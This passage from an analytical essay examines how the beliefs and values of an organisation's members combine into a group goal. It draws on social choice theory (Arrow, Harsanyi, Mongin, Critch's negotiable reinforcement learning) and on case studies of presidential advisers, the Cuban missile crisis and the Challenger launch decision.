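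Giving up independence allows points systems, such as the Borda count. Suppose each committee member gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Delay gets 9 points, and release and stop get 6 each. Now suppose the committee adds a fourth option, release without the usual tests, which would double the chance of an accident and so is worth 10 − 200p. Every member thinks this is worse than an ordinary release. The three optimists rank it second and everyone else ranks it last, so on a scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, release and delay get 13 each, stop gets 10 and the untested release gets 6. Adding the fourth option has moved release from joint last to joint first. An observer using this method could therefore attribute a different goal to the committee depending on who wrote the list of options.

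### One risk and the median member

Disagreement about a single risk is much less troublesome than Arrow's theorem might suggest. When members share the same values and differ only over p, the chance of an accident, the value of each option is a straight line in p. So is the gap between any two options, and a straight line can cross zero only once. On the committee, the three gaps are:

- release minus delay: 4 − 75p, which changes sign at about 0.053
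- release minus stop: 10 − 100p, which changes sign at 0.1
- delay minus stop: 6 − 25p, which changes sign at 0.24

These three points divide the possible estimates into four bands, and everyone in the same band has the same ranking.

| Estimate of p | Ranking | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.053 | Release, delay, stop | Three (all at 0.02) |
| 0.053 to 0.1 | Delay, release, stop | None |
| 0.1 to 0.24 | Delay, stop, release | Two (0.12 and 0.15) |
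| Above 0.24 | Stop, delay, release | Two (0.30 and 0.40) |

The member with the median estimate, 0.12, ranks delay first, then stop, then release. A majority agrees with this ranking on every pair. Delay beats stop by five votes to two, and both delay and stop beat release by four to three.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of conditions that prevent cycles, gives the general proof, which Rothstein published in 1991, that the majority ranking is the median member's own ranking. From the lowest estimate of risk to the highest, preference between any two options can switch only once. So if the median member prefers one option to another, either everyone with a lower estimate agrees or everyone with a higher estimate does. Either group forms a majority when the median member joins it. Since this is true of every pair of options, the majority ranking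 matches the median member's and cannot contain a cycle.

Anyone who wanted to know how this committee would vote, on these options or on any others that depended only on p, could ask the member at 0.12. That member has no special power and does not hold the most common view. The economist Aanund Hylland once remarked that there is nothing undemocratic about one person turning out to be on the winning side on every issue.

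Disagreement about only one risk also limits how many different rankings members can have. According to the survey, members whose preferences switch only once on each pair of m options can have at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings between them. That is four for three options, as on the committee, and 46 for ten options, out of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

The median is also harder to manipulate than the average. If the two most worried members each claimed that the chance of an accident was 0.7, the median would still be 0.12, but the committee's average would rise from 0.147 to about 0.247, which would change its best option from delay to stop.

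The result is weaker for an even number of members. If the member at 0.40 resigned, the two middle estimates would be 0.02 and 0.12. Delay would still beat stop, by five votes to one, but release would tie with both of them. The committee would have no cycle of strict preferences, but no proper ranking either, because two options that tie with a third should tie with each other.

A more serious limitation is that the gaps can cross zero only once. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, show that when people may also choose lotteries between options, this holds only if each member's values are in effect a weighted average of those of the two most extreme members, with weights that shift steadily from one end to the other. The committee meets this condition. For example, a member who puts the chance of an accident at 0.12 values a release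 at 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−90) = −2, which is a weighted average of the values assigned by someone certain of safety (10) and someone certain of an accident (−90).

It is easy to find a case where people who disagree about risk cannot share one stable ranking. Suppose a machine can have one or two safety valves, and each valve fails with probability p, independently of the other. With one valve, the machine is worth 10 − 100p. A second valve costs 4, but then an accident happens only if both fail, so the machine is worth 6 − 100p². Three engineers estimate p at 0.01, 0.30 and 0.97.

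The median engineer prefers two valves (−3 against −20). The other two prefer one, because the optimist thinks a second valve is unnecessary (9 against 5.99) and the pessimist thinks it would fail too (−87 against −88.09). The majority therefore disagrees with the median engineer, although all three have the same values and disagree about only one number.

### A second risk can produce a cycle

Most organisations face more than one danger. Suppose a factory's three managers must choose one of three designs, and they all know that exactly one of three faults will occur. They agree on what each design would be worth with each fault.

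| | First fault | Second fault | Third fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Design B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Design C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each manager expects a different fault, giving it a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Their expected values are as follows.

| Fault the manager expects | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | B, C, A |
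| Third | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | C, A, B |

Three managers want exactly the same thing but disagree about risk. Each has a consistent ranking of options A, B and C, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the group a ranking.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the managers vote first between A and B, and then between the winner and C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. Someone who read the minutes of three such meetings might conclude that the factory's aims kept changing, even though only the order of voting had changed.

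Even slight disagreement can produce the cycle. It appears whenever each manager gives their own fault a probability above one-third and splits the rest equally between the other two. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, each manager values the designs at 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, and majority voting still produces a cycle. More discussion would make the cycle less harmful, since the managers would care less which design won, but the cycle would remain until they agreed completely.

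The median result fails here because describing a manager's beliefs now takes two numbers (the third probability follows from the other two), so there may be no way to order the managers from least to most worried. If they all agreed that the second and third faults were equally likely and disagreed only about the first, one number would describe each manager's beliefs, and the median manager's ranking would win.

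### Averaging beliefs and adding up values

The factory could average its managers' probabilities instead of taking a majority vote. Each fault then gets a probability of one-third, and each design is worth 1. This ranking is consistent, although a three-way tie does little to help the factory choose a design.

Averaging the members' probabilities works whenever they differ only in their beliefs, because an option's expected value at the average probability is the average of the members' expected values. For example, releasing the committee's product is worth −4.7 at the average estimate of 0.147, and −4.7 is also the average of 8, 8, 8, −2, −5, −20 and −30. If every member expects more from one option than from another, the first option's average must be higher too, so this method respects the Pareto condition. Economists call it linear pooling, and it works with any non-negative weights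 that add up to one.

The weights can matter, though less here than one might expect. If the other six members share the remaining weight equally, the committee's average favours stopping only when the chief holds at least about two-thirds of the total.

When members agree about the odds and differ only in their values, the corresponding method is to add up their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks options by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that respecting unanimity in this setting leads to a utilitarian ranking, in which society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

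Suppose two members agree that the chance of an accident is 0.1, but one puts the loss at 100 and the other at 20. The first values release at 0 and delay at 3.5, and the second values them at 8 and 5.5. With equal weights, delay ranks higher, by a total of 9 to 8. If the second member has more than 1.4 times the weight of the first, release ranks higher.

Harsanyi avoided Arrow's impossibility result by taking into account how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow had excluded. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi's theorem does not resolve that objection, because it does not specify how much weight each person's utility should get. Anyone who uses it to attribute a goal to a company has to find the weights elsewhere, perhaps by looking at who gets their way when members' interests conflict.

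### When members differ in both

Neither method is enough when members disagree about both probabilities and utilities. Suppose the organisation must be a Bayesian agent like its members, ranking options by expected utility with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that in general only a dictatorial ranking can then respect the Pareto condition.

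Suppose one member of a company thinks the chance of a clean result in a forthcoming safety test is 0.9, and another thinks it is 0.3. The company uses 0.6 and ranks options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Under a proposed deal, the first member gains 1 if the result is clean and loses 2 if it is not, while the second gains 0.1 either way.

The first member expects to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so both want the deal. But the company uses a probability of 0.6 and calculates that the first member will lose 0.2 on average. With equal weights, this loss outweighs the second member's gain, and the company rejects a deal that everyone in it wants. Giving the first member less weight does not solve the problem unless that weight is zero, because the company will still reject the deal if the second member's gain is small enough.

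The same is true of the second member, who would happily lose 1 if the result were clean to gain 1 if it were not. The company could adopt the first member's estimate of 0.9, and then the company and the first member would always agree about what was good for the first member. But the company would still disagree with the second member about the odds, so the second member's weight would have to be zero. The first member would then be a dictator, because the company would have that member's beliefs and values.

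In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin explains that a stronger Pareto condition makes the result even worse. If the organisation must also be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and must prefer one option whenever some member strictly prefers it and no member prefers the other, then no Bayesian ranking is possible under the theorem's technical conditions. Relaxing the requirement that the group be Bayesian does not help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a much wider class of preferences.

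The aggregation test requires an organisation to have one set of beliefs and one set of values, and to want whatever all its members want (the Pareto condition). If the members disagree about both beliefs and values, the organisation can usually pass only by adopting one person's view. The test would then give the same answer as looking for the prevailing view. Its supporters can avoid this problem by relaxing the Pareto condition, and there is a good independent reason to do so.

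### Agreement for opposite reasons

Two people can want the same action because they disagree about both what it will do and what they want it to do. Mongin imagined a poor, traditional country considering a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people think the bridge will sweep away the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others want to keep the old way of life, and think the bridge will bring a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone therefore wants the bridge. Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

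Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel. Suppose each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and each gives himself a 0.85 chance of winning. Each expects a fight to be worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, so both want one. (In the original example losing is worth −5, and each man expects to gain only 0.10.)

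The two men could not both want to fight if they held the same beliefs. Let q be the chance that the first man wins. He wants to fight if q − 2(1 − q) is above zero, which requires q to be more than two-thirds. His opponent wants to fight if (1 − q) − 2q is above zero, which requires q to be less than one-third, so no value of q satisfies both conditions.

The Pareto condition implies that the two of them, as a group, want the duel. But one will gain 1 and the other will lose 2, so the total is −1 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not treat the agreement as a reason to favour the duel, though they do not argue that society should forbid it.

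Mongin argues that a preference counts for the group because of the reasons behind it. When the members' reasons conflict, an observer has no basis for adopting their conclusion, even if it is unanimous. This is compatible with people being entitled to decide their own affairs, whatever their reasons, because Mongin distinguishes that principle about the authority of a decision from the Pareto condition, which concerns what is better for the group. A board's unanimous vote may therefore bind the company without revealing any goal that the directors share, just as legislators can pass a bill for conflicting reasons.

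### Limiting what unanimity can settle

Gilboa and colleagues keep a narrower version of the Pareto condition, which applies only to options for which every member agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that a Bayesian society meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition covers only options whose probabilities members agree on, yet it also requires society to average the probabilities they dispute.

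The two sets of weights do not have to match. A company could rely mostly on its engineers for the chance of an accident, and mostly on its owners for how much an accident would matter. In the duel, equal weights on the two men's beliefs give each an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 0.5, so the group prefers peace. Howard Raiffa had noticed in 1968 that averaging experts' beliefs and values separately could produce a choice that every expert opposed, and he thought the averages were right. Without extra conditions, the theorem allows dictatorship, because one person could have all the weight.

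Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball and put it back without showing the other. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Before drawing, both would have said 82 per cent. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. If both drew white balls, they will therefore agree on 10 per cent, even though the total is even.

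If both say 10 per cent, their average is 10 per cent. But the observer can work out that both must have drawn a white ball, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this kind of case as an objection to the narrower Pareto condition, and credits Mongin and Marcus Pivato with the name "complementary ignorance". On a real committee, two members may each have seen a different warning sign and concluded that the danger is still modest. Averaging their estimates would ignore what the two signs imply together. If the members first told each other what they had seen and then gave their estimates, the problem would largely disappear.

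*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) counts a unanimous preference only if a single belief could justify it for every member. Members do not have to hold that belief, or even agree about the odds. The duel fails this test because q cannot be both above two-thirds and below one-third. An exchange of goods between people with different tastes passes, because tastes cannot be mistaken in the way beliefs can.

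Other economists allow the group to have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), each probability in society's set is a weighted average of its members' beliefs. The committee's set could run from 0.12 to 0.20, or cover the whole range from 0.02 to 0.40, but it could not include 0.50, because no member's estimate is that high.

The committee could use the set by ranking one option above another only if it is better at every probability in the set. With the range from 0.12 to 0.20, the committee would rank delay first, stop second and release third. With the full range, it could not rank any two of the three.

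A small set of probabilities thus makes an organisation look decisive, which may tempt an observer to choose one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives a condition that limits this choice when members regard several probabilities as plausible. The group's set must be large enough to reflect every combination of their plausible beliefs. In particular, it must include any probability that all of them find plausible. An observer who says that a company is confident about a risk when everyone in it is uncertain would break this condition.

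### Weights that follow successful predictions

All these methods limit the influence of agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. A coalition might instead accept such agreements, since all its members expect to benefit from them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this would involve for two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. The parties choose the machine's policy in advance and want an efficient one, meaning that there is no other policy under which both expect to do better.

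Critch proved that a machine following an efficient policy must evaluate how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs, and must change the weight it gives each party's interests as evidence comes in. Each party's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed.

Suppose the two members who disagreed about the safety test start with equal weights. The first gave a clean result a chance of 0.9 and the second a chance of 0.3. If the result is clean, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1. If each gives a second clean result the same chance as before, that result makes the ratio 9 to 1. If the first result had been bad, the ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.7, or 1 to 7.

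Critch compares this to settling a bet. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get by sharing. A robot that gave their interests fixed, equal weights would always cut the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 and a whole cake is worth only 30.

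Parties with the same beliefs always give the same probability to what happens, so their weights never change and the policy reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restated the theorem more precisely and built a simple agent that settled bets in this way.

The theorem implies that a test for a stable ranking can miss a lasting agreement. Suppose that after a clean result the first member values release at 2 more than delay, and the second values delay at 3 more than release. With equal weights the coalition would delay, because 3 is more than 2. With weights of 3 to 1 in the first member's favour it releases, because 3 × 2 is more than 1 × 3. The coalition has switched from the second member's preferred option to the first's, although neither member's values have changed. A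 historian who applied Krasner's persistence check would conclude that the coalition had no lasting goal, even though both members had been following a single agreement from the start.

In Critch's theorem, a member who forecasts well gets more of what they want, because each member agreed to give up influence in circumstances they thought unlikely in exchange for more influence in circumstances they thought likely. This goes beyond ordinary learning, in which a sensible organisation gives more weight to the forecasts of people who have forecast well. Accuracy alone would not justify giving more weight to someone's preferences; an engineer who was right about a test, for example, has not shown that her views on pay deserve more attention.

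For the same reason, this kind of coalition would fight the duel. Each man expects to gain 0.55 by his own beliefs, so an agreement not to fight would be inefficient. Critch and the economists who restrict the Pareto condition therefore disagree about whether a group should act on beliefs that cannot all be true. The restrictions seem better suited to deciding what is good for an organisation. Critch's theorem better describes what its members might agree to if they could make the agreement binding.

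That condition is hard for a company or a government to meet. Critch assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, and that the machine will carry out the policy even when one of them regrets it. A director who lost influence after a test result could resign, lobby colleagues or dispute the result. Critch also notes that the parties might misstate their beliefs to get better terms, and that an efficient policy can be unfair, since a policy that served only one party would count as efficient. An observer should therefore look for evidence of such an agreement before using it to explain an organisation's changes of direction. Evidence could include a rule that gives a department more control of the budget if its forecasts come true.

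### The rankings that everyone already accepts

An organisation may also have a partial ranking that needs no weights. All seven members of the committee think that an ordinary release is better than a release without the usual tests, because 10 − 100p is higher than 10 − 200p whenever p is above zero. This unanimity is not spurious, because the members want the same things and any belief they might share, except certainty that the product is safe, would justify the same preference.

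The members are not unanimous about any pair of the original options. It is more accurate to call the committee's ranking incomplete than to say that the committee is indifferent wherever its members disagree. If it were indifferent in those cases, it would be indifferent between the tested release and delay, and between delay and the untested release, which the three optimists value at 6 against 5.5 for delay. It should then be indifferent between the two kinds of release, but all seven members prefer the tested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A procedure that may treat indifference in this inconsistent way, and meets Arrow's other conditions, gives a veto to each member of some group. In a committee that acts only on unanimous preferences, that group includes every member.

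An incomplete ranking can be very stable. Any of the seven, as chief, would choose an ordinary release over an untested one, so an observer can safely say that the committee prefers to test its products. But this supports fewer predictions than it seems to. If a deadline left no time for the usual tests, the committee would have to choose between an untested release and a delay. An optimistic chief would release the product, while any of the other four members, as chief, would delay it.

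## Whose perception of risk guides a divided organisation

If the chief of the seven-member committee estimates the risk independently of the other six members, the chief will release the product when optimistic and stop it when worried. But real chiefs take advice. If advisers often change the chief's mind, an analyst who studied only the chief would misjudge what the organisation would do, even where the chief has the final say.

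### Presidents and the people in the room

The largest test of this comes from American foreign policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings from 1947 to 1988 at which presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with their advisers. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 uninterrupted stretches of speech by 1,134 people.

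Jost and colleagues wanted to know whether meetings full of hawks, people who favour the use of force, led to more hostile decisions. They estimated hawkishness from biographies, because labelling people hawks for recommending an attack would have been circular. Cold War surveys of the American foreign policy elite included fifteen relevant questions, for example about using force to contain communism, and recorded each person's party, education, and military and diplomatic experience. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the answers from these backgrounds, then used it to score everyone who spoke at the meetings.

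They found 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (anything from a threat to the use of force) and 248 cooperative. That is about one conflictual decision for every four meetings. The table gives the number their models predict for a single meeting as hawkishness rises from its lowest to highest value, with other factors held constant.

| Whose hawkishness varies | Lowest | Highest |
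|---|---|---|
| Everyone who spoke (simple average) | 0.093 | 0.608 |
| Advisers (weighted by how often they spoke) | 0.136 | 0.420 |
| The president | 0.262 | 0.278 |

Jost and colleagues found that the most hawkish set of advisers was associated with three times as many conflictual decisions as the least hawkish. The president's own hawkishness score made almost no difference, even though the study counted only decisions he had approved.

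The transcripts suggest how advisers could matter so much. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the president's contributions were requests for information or advice, and participants openly disagreed in 64 per cent of meetings. In a separate sample of 425 meetings, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than people at the 20th.

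Several checks make it less likely, though still possible, that the result arises simply because hawkish presidents hire hawks. Differences between administrations accounted for only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness, and the result held when Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration. It also held when they used monthly data on the council's senior members and America's military disputes instead of the meetings. But a president who had privately decided on a confrontation could still have called in the generals that week.

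The finding about presidents is much weaker than the finding about advisers. Biography is a crude guide to anyone's opinions, and the errors are less likely to average out over eight presidents than over a thousand advisers. Jost and colleagues warn that one unusual president could distort the result.

An adviser's job may matter as well as their outlook. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that officials can usually learn more about an adversary's forces than about its domestic politics, so an adviser's position in the bureaucracy affects both what they report and how certain they sound. The figures in Jost and colleagues are compatible with this. With hawkishness held constant, each extra participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14 per cent more conflictual decisions, and each extra participant from an intelligence agency with about 38 per cent more.

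*No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) drew attention to the balance of experience between leaders and advisers, which suggests that a veteran president would be harder to sway. Jost and colleagues tested this and found that hawkish advisers had as much effect under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. In later work, however, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues stress that leaders design procedures to control how much influence advisers have (*The Role of Advisors*, 2025). According to MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer presented evidence in April 2026 that hawks seem to have an advantage over doves in advisory discussions. If so, even an average of advisers' views weighted by speaking time would understate the hawks' influence.

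The results don't clearly favour either the modal or the prevailing view. They count against treating a leader's general outlook as a guide to policy, but a president who adopts his advisers' estimate of a danger still has the prevailing view when he decides. They don't support relying on the most common view either. If one hawk with a score of 0.8 does 60 per cent of the talking and four doves with scores of 0.3 share the rest, the average weighted by share of the talking is 0.6, although the most common score is 0.3.

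Hawkishness also combines beliefs and values. A hawk may think an adversary more dangerous than a dove does, or may be less averse to war. So the study shows that it matters which advisers are present, but it cannot show that presidents adopted their advisers' estimates of risk.

### Shared errors

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments to test whether discussion corrects individual mistakes about danger. Each experiment concerned a bias that can make people more warlike. One was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Another was the tendency to see an adversary's harmful acts as deliberate. The third was a willingness to gamble when every option involves a loss. For example, people often prefer a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 to a certain loss of 50, although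 the average loss from the gamble is 60.

Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups did about as badly as like-minded ones and were slightly more likely to fail to agree.

Like the ten members who relied on one test report, these groups may have gained little from their size because their members shared the same errors. If nine people all overestimate the chance of an attack by 0.05, and each also makes an independent error of about 0.09, averaging their estimates cuts the independent error to about 0.03 but leaves the shared error unchanged. An analyst predicting such a group can learn about the shared error from any member, but to account for the independent errors, the analyst still has to find out whose estimate guides the group.

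The experiments also show that a decision rule can explain only so much, because replacing a committee of equals with a hierarchy does little good if every member is wrong in the same direction. It is less certain that these results apply to cabinets, since the members of an experimental group have no shared history and their careers don't depend on the answer.

### Kennedy and the missiles in Turkey

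When American officials discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first expected to bomb them. Within four days, many in the group of advisers, later known as the ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), had moved towards supporting a naval blockade.

An estimate of risk helped the case for blockading Cuba in 1962. According to the minutes of 20 October in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would not use force to get its ships through. He admitted that a blockade would be slow to remove the Soviet missiles and might make the United States look weaker. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still preferred an air strike, but President Kennedy chose the blockade.

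The estimate was right about the ships. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) recounts that those carrying suspect cargo did not challenge the blockade, but that work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove the fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Turkey owned these missiles, and the Americans controlled their warheads.

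Kennedy was ready to consider trading away the Jupiter missiles. In the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he calls them obsolete and says that many people would think the exchange a good one. He did not want to risk war over missiles of little military value, and told the group that "we have to face up to the possibility of some kind of a trade".

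Most of President Kennedy's advisers disagreed. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department feared that the Soviet Union would next demand the removal of nuclear weapons from the whole NATO area. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said the United States would seem to be selling out an ally. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, and Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the president's brother, wanted to keep the issues of Turkey and Cuba separate. The historian Sheldon Stern, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, describes the opposition on the tapes as almost unanimous.

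Everyone present wanted the missiles out of Cuba. They disagreed partly about whether Khrushchev would still accept his first offer. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought he might, while Kennedy kept predicting that Khrushchev would return to his demand about Turkey. They also disagreed about what would do more damage to NATO. Bundy feared that a trade would hurt the alliance. Kennedy replied that allies who applauded a refusal to trade today would regret it once fighting began and the Soviet Union seized Berlin.

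Some advisers changed their views during the day, though not all in the same direction. McNamara had argued for the blockade a week earlier. After gunners in Cuba fired on American reconnaissance planes and a Soviet missile shot one down, he said that an invasion had become "almost inevitable". The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) reports that the Joint Chiefs wanted a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later.

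McNamara also hoped to make a Soviet attack on Turkey less likely. Vice President Lyndon Johnson then asked why the United States, if it was prepared to give up the use of its missiles in Turkey, should not trade them for the ones in Cuba. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, had said that morning that even raising the matter with the Turks would be extremely unsettling, but he now thought the United States could accept the Soviet offer and assign submarines to the area instead.

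That evening Kennedy called eight advisers into the Oval Office. Robert Kennedy was about to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Rusk suggested he say that the United States could not agree to a public exchange, but that the president would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. The group quickly accepted this. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles the next morning.

Deference to the president probably explains part of why people who had opposed a trade all day accepted one so quickly, but secrecy also made the trade less harmful. Suppose that holding out does no harm if Khrushchev gives way and 100 units of harm if he refuses, while an open trade is certain to end the crisis but does 10 units of harm to the alliance. Anyone who puts the chance of a refusal below 10 per cent should hold out. If secrecy reduces the harm to 2 units, only someone who puts that chance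 below 2 per cent should still do so. An adviser who put it at 5 per cent would therefore oppose the open trade and accept the secret one, without changing their estimate of how likely Khrushchev was to refuse.

An analyst who relied on the most common view among the advisers would have predicted a refusal. That prediction would have been half right, because Kennedy's letter to Khrushchev kept Turkey out of the public bargain. Stern thinks Kennedy agreed to the letter largely to placate his advisers and never believed it would be enough.

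The prevailing view did better. Kennedy stated his position in the morning, many hours before the promise to Dobrynin, so an analyst could have attributed it to the government without hindsight. It was also clear who would decide. In *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987), Bundy recalls that nobody forgot that "the decisions must be those of one man". The advisers' arguments influenced the form of the settlement more than they influenced Kennedy's estimate of the danger, which makes this day an exception to the broader pattern in American foreign policy meetings.

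An analyst who used the decision rule would reach the same result, but only after finding out what Kennedy believed. The rule still mattered a great deal, because if every adviser had held a veto, the group could not have agreed on a trade or an air strike, and the blockade would probably have continued while the missiles became operational.

Looking for a stable ranking of aims works badly here. Krasner's top category includes both protecting an alliance and avoiding a war, so it does not help when the two conflict. The public record he relied on would also have misled him. The day the crisis ended, Kennedy telephoned former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and falsely told them that he had turned down the exchange. A historian who believed him would have concluded that the government put loyalty to Turkey above a quick settlement.

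Kennedy knew he was recording the meetings, which is one reason for caution about the tapes. Welch and Blight say that nobody else knew, except possibly his brother. Kennedy may have wanted posterity to hear him being reasonable, but his secret actions suggest that he meant what he said. Besides making the promise, he worked with Rusk on a fallback in which the UN Secretary-General would propose the trade, so that Kennedy could accept it as a neutral plan.

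Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, found from earlier evidence that Kennedy's promise was hedged and that the documents did not show what he would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Rusk's later disclosure of the fallback makes a public trade look more likely, but nobody can be sure because Kennedy never had to choose between a public trade and an attack.

### The night before the *Challenger* launch

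On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch.

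NASA officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice, and Thiokol's team broke off the call to talk privately. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, described what followed. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers tried one last time to explain the danger. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, then decided to recommend a launch. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

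The disagreement about risk at NASA went well beyond one evening's dispute about O-rings. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and management the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

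The 24 safe shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger* were poor evidence for the managers' figure. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent, so the engineers' figure predicted that record nearly as well. The loss of *Challenger* was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

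An observer who judged the managers by the engineers' figure would misread their values, just as outsiders could misread the committee's. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, a decision to launch implies valuing the shuttle and its crew at less than 100 times the benefit of the flight, which looks callous. But a manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 could value them at nearly 100,000 times the benefit and still launch.

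That defence works only if the managers believed their figures. Feynman suggested that NASA might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure its funding, or that managers were sincere and astonishingly out of touch with their engineers. If NASA was exaggerating, 1 in 100,000 was a public position, like the tobacco company's claim that smoking is safe. Feynman's figures also concern the general risk of a flight, so we cannot tell from them what Thiokol's four managers thought about the cold that night.

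The most common view at Thiokol depends on whom the analyst counts. If everyone in the room counts, the obvious view to attribute to the company is that of the engineers, who opposed the launch. Counting only people with the authority to decide leaves four managers, who all ended up supporting the launch. But earlier that evening Lund had presented the advice against launching, and another of the four, Joe Kilminster, had backed it, so a count of managers at that point would not have predicted the decision.

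The formal decision rule required several approvals, which should make an organisation more careful than its members, according to Csaszar and Eklund's calculations. George Hardy, a NASA official on the call, said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which gave the contractor an effective veto. But the burden of proof had changed. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. Requiring proof of danger rather than proof of safety lets a launch go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' original advice, so their power to stop the launch did not help.

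A stable ranking of goals is even harder to find, since Thiokol reversed its recommendation in a single evening with little new evidence. The commission concluded that management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. An analyst could infer that Thiokol ranked accommodating the customer above caution. But one decision cannot show that the ranking lasted, and the managers may have persuaded themselves that the risk was small.

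The prevailing view best explains whose judgement became Thiokol's, because the four managers could decide the recommendation and the engineers could not. Unlike Kennedy's position on Turkey, though, it would have been a poor forecast of the decision a few hours earlier. An analyst also needs to consider the pressure from NASA and the reversed burden of proof to explain why Lund and Kilminster changed sides. The working rule, as opposed to the one on paper, therefore explains more about *Challenger* than about the missile crisis.

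### Outsiders reading a divided state

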